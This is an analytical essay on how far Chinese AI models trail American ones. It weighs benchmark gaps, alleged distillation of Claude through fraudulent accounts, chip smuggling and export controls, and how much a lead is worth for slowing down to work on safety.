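CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) identified the American models most similar to GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 figures are the time between those models' releases and GLM-5.2's release in June 2026. The Kimi K3 estimate is a judgement by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Kimi K3*.

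Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far a Chinese model was behind by finding the first publicly available American model that had reached its score. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither model had changed. The measured gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so it depends on the date of the measurement. Raschka also notes that American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

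Gaps in test scores are harder to interpret than gaps in time. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University found that the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A small gap can mean that the test is too easy. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one mathematics test and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5 per cent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 80.1 per cent.

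A harder test can therefore suddenly reopen a gap. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?"), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world to twelfth when the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026. The new version added realistic software and science tasks and more private questions. Kimi scored 47 points on it, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Qi thinks the new version is closer to what users now want AI to do, which is to complete long and difficult work. Raschka's figure of 93 days comes from a different Artificial Analysis index.

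The claims made for Kimi K3 in July look too strong. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the model beat the leading American models in tests of web page building. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that "China has caught up in frontier AI", in a report quoted by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. But in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found the model significantly below the frontier. The gap has still probably narrowed. The British institute put it at four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

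### What can close a lead whatever chip firms spend

If models depended only on computing power, China would be one to two years behind. Most estimates of the model gap are between three and nine months, so Chinese labs must be making up much of the difference in other ways.

One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is standard, but American developers object when competitors use it on their models without permission. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank SCSP, collects the allegations. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies, including 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba. MiniMax, another of the four, reportedly redirected nearly half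 its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

These counts come from a competitor, and they measure how much the companies may have copied, not how much the copying helped them. SCSP warns that the narrowing of the gap does not prove that distillation was the cause, because Chinese engineers have also made real advances. The gap has not narrowed steadily. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, it shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, it was 5 points.

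Distillation also makes the follower's progress depend on the leader's. If a Chinese lab needs six months to copy each new American model, it stays about six months behind whether American progress is fast or slow. Slower progress at American chip firms would then delay both countries' models and leave the lead unchanged. The follower can shorten the gap by copying faster, but it needs its own research to get ahead.

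Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Without the smuggled chips in the median estimate, China would have about two-thirds as much computing power. At the worldwide growth rate, it would need about four months to make up the difference, or roughly two to eight months across the full range of estimates.

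By this measure, stopping smuggling could do more for the lead than avoiding the loss of research at home. In the simple model, a 24 per cent cut in research set computing power back by about three months after five years. Enforcement would not take legitimate sales from American firms, though they would need to find other buyers for some of the chips they now sell to intermediaries.

Chinese labs have also learned to do more with each chip. Qi credits their rapid progress to better algorithms, model designs and training methods, developed with far less computing power than American labs had. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The export controls may have encouraged these savings, since a lab short of chips has a good reason to look for them.

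More efficient training closes the gap with the leader only until the leader adopts the same methods. Chinese developers publish many of their models, which helps American labs learn from them. A lab with nine times the computing power can then use those methods to train a much larger model. Improvements kept secret give a longer advantage, but they are harder for outsiders to confirm.

Qi suggests that the American lead may now be growing again because American companies are making their models harder to copy. Chinese labs would then have to rely more on their own chips, data and methods, and the shortage of computing power would matter more. The recent scores are weak evidence for this because the index changed, but the argument is reasonable.

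### How forecasts of an AI race treat the controls

Forecasts of the AI race usually treat export controls as a limit on China and assume they don't affect progress at American chip firms. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, partly because of the controls. China later catches up somewhat by stealing an American model. The scenario does not slow American chip progress to account for lost sales to China.

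Somala and Bye expect the controls to keep Huawei from catching up with Nvidia by 2030. Like the economic models described earlier, their forecast treats the loss at home as zero. Parrack considers what would happen if the controls failed, but takes the American advantage to be the present nine-to-one ratio.

Including the home effect reduces the advantage but may not change the conclusion. The table below combines Parrack's ratio with ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total. The third row assumes the 24 per cent research cut and a response of 0.5, and shows the result after five years. The last row adds a year of open chip sales, using the Institute for Progress scenario in which China buys the equivalent of 26 per cent of Nvidia's output.

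| Case | United States, million H100-equivalents | China, million H100-equivalents | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No home effect | 24 | 2.7 | 9 to 1 |
| 2.4 per cent research cut | 24 | 2.7 | 8.7 to 1 |
| 24 per cent research cut | 18 | 2.7 | 6.7 to 1 |
| One year of open chip sales | 24 | 8.7 | 2.8 to 1 |

The rows hold everything else at its present level, so they show the relative sizes of the effects and are not forecasts. One year of sales without export controls narrows the gap much more than five years of the largest slowdown in domestic R&D.

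The last row depends on Beijing letting companies buy that many chips, which it has not done recently. If they bought only a tenth as many, the ratio would be about 7.4 to 1, close to the result with a 24 per cent research cut. The loss of research at home could then matter as much as denying China the chips. But the 24 per cent cut assumes full decoupling, and a control on AI chips alone would reduce research much less.

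The effect of export controls on research at home could grow if AI systems do more of the work in AI research. Parrack argues that a country with more computing power could then use more AI systems as researchers and run more experiments, so an advantage in chips would lead to faster progress. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares strict enforcement of the controls with trading them for Chinese concessions, and treats this feedback as central to the debate. If the feedback is strong, a small shortfall of chips in either country would have larger consequences later. Since China starts with less computing power and the controls take more from it, the feedback generally strengthens the case for the controls. It would weaken that case if the controls took more computing power from American firms than from China.

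National totals can also overstate the lead of any one lab. Parrack discusses the possibility that China pools its computing power and the United States cannot. If five American companies split nine units equally and China put its one unit into a single project, each American company would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. That advantage would be much more sensitive to a loss at home. American firms could reduce that risk by sharing chips or merging projects, though competition law and rivalry would make both difficult.

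### What a lead is worth

Some researchers value a lead because it would let American labs slow down, or "pace" themselves, while they work on making AI safe. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important gap is the one that would exist if American labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, people and data, and what it gets from the United States through routes such as smuggling, distillation and spying.

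The division matters because the second part should slow when American labs do. Suppose the lead is six months and American labs cut their pace in half:

- If Chinese labs keep their full pace, the gap closes by half a month every month, and the lead lasts a year.
- If half of Chinese progress depends on American models and also slows by half, China moves at three-quarters of its former pace. The lead lasts two years.

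In this example, blocking distillation would slow Chinese progress overall, but a larger share of the remaining progress would continue when American labs slowed down. Chip controls reduce both the progress that China produces for itself and the progress that depends on buying American hardware.

Parrack is optimistic about slowing the release of new models, because a lab that does so keeps its chips and can use them for safety research or speed up again if China gets close. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also argues that there is room to slow down, but recommends that Washington secure Chinese restraint in return.

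A lead over China provides this time only if American labs stop racing one another, and export controls do nothing to stop that race. On the index that Qi describes, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 62. Anthropic's nearest competitors are therefore American, and if it slowed down, they would overtake it long before a Chinese lab caught up.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that a lead in AI is too short-lived to rely on. AI is software and spreads quickly, and the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Abiri opposes dropping safety rules to stay ahead, because a country that did so would give up lasting protection for an advantage that might be gone within months.

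The evidence since then supports part of this. The lead has stayed short but has not disappeared. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and the gap has never fallen below four months. American labs have kept their lead by repeatedly releasing better models, so a government cannot count on the lead lasting if they stop. The percentages Abiri uses understate the gap on difficult tasks.

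A supporter of export controls can accept Abiri's argument about safety rules, because a chip control can lengthen the lead without weakening those rules. But the controls have to stay in force for as long as the government wants the longer lead. Over that time, any loss of research at home builds up, and China gets closer to making the chips itself.

A short lead can also be worth more than its length in months suggests. Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but added that "the months are denser now". If AI improves twice as fast, a four-month lead covers as much progress as eight months did before. A country that used those months to fix security holes or test a dangerous model could benefit even if its rival caught up soon afterwards.
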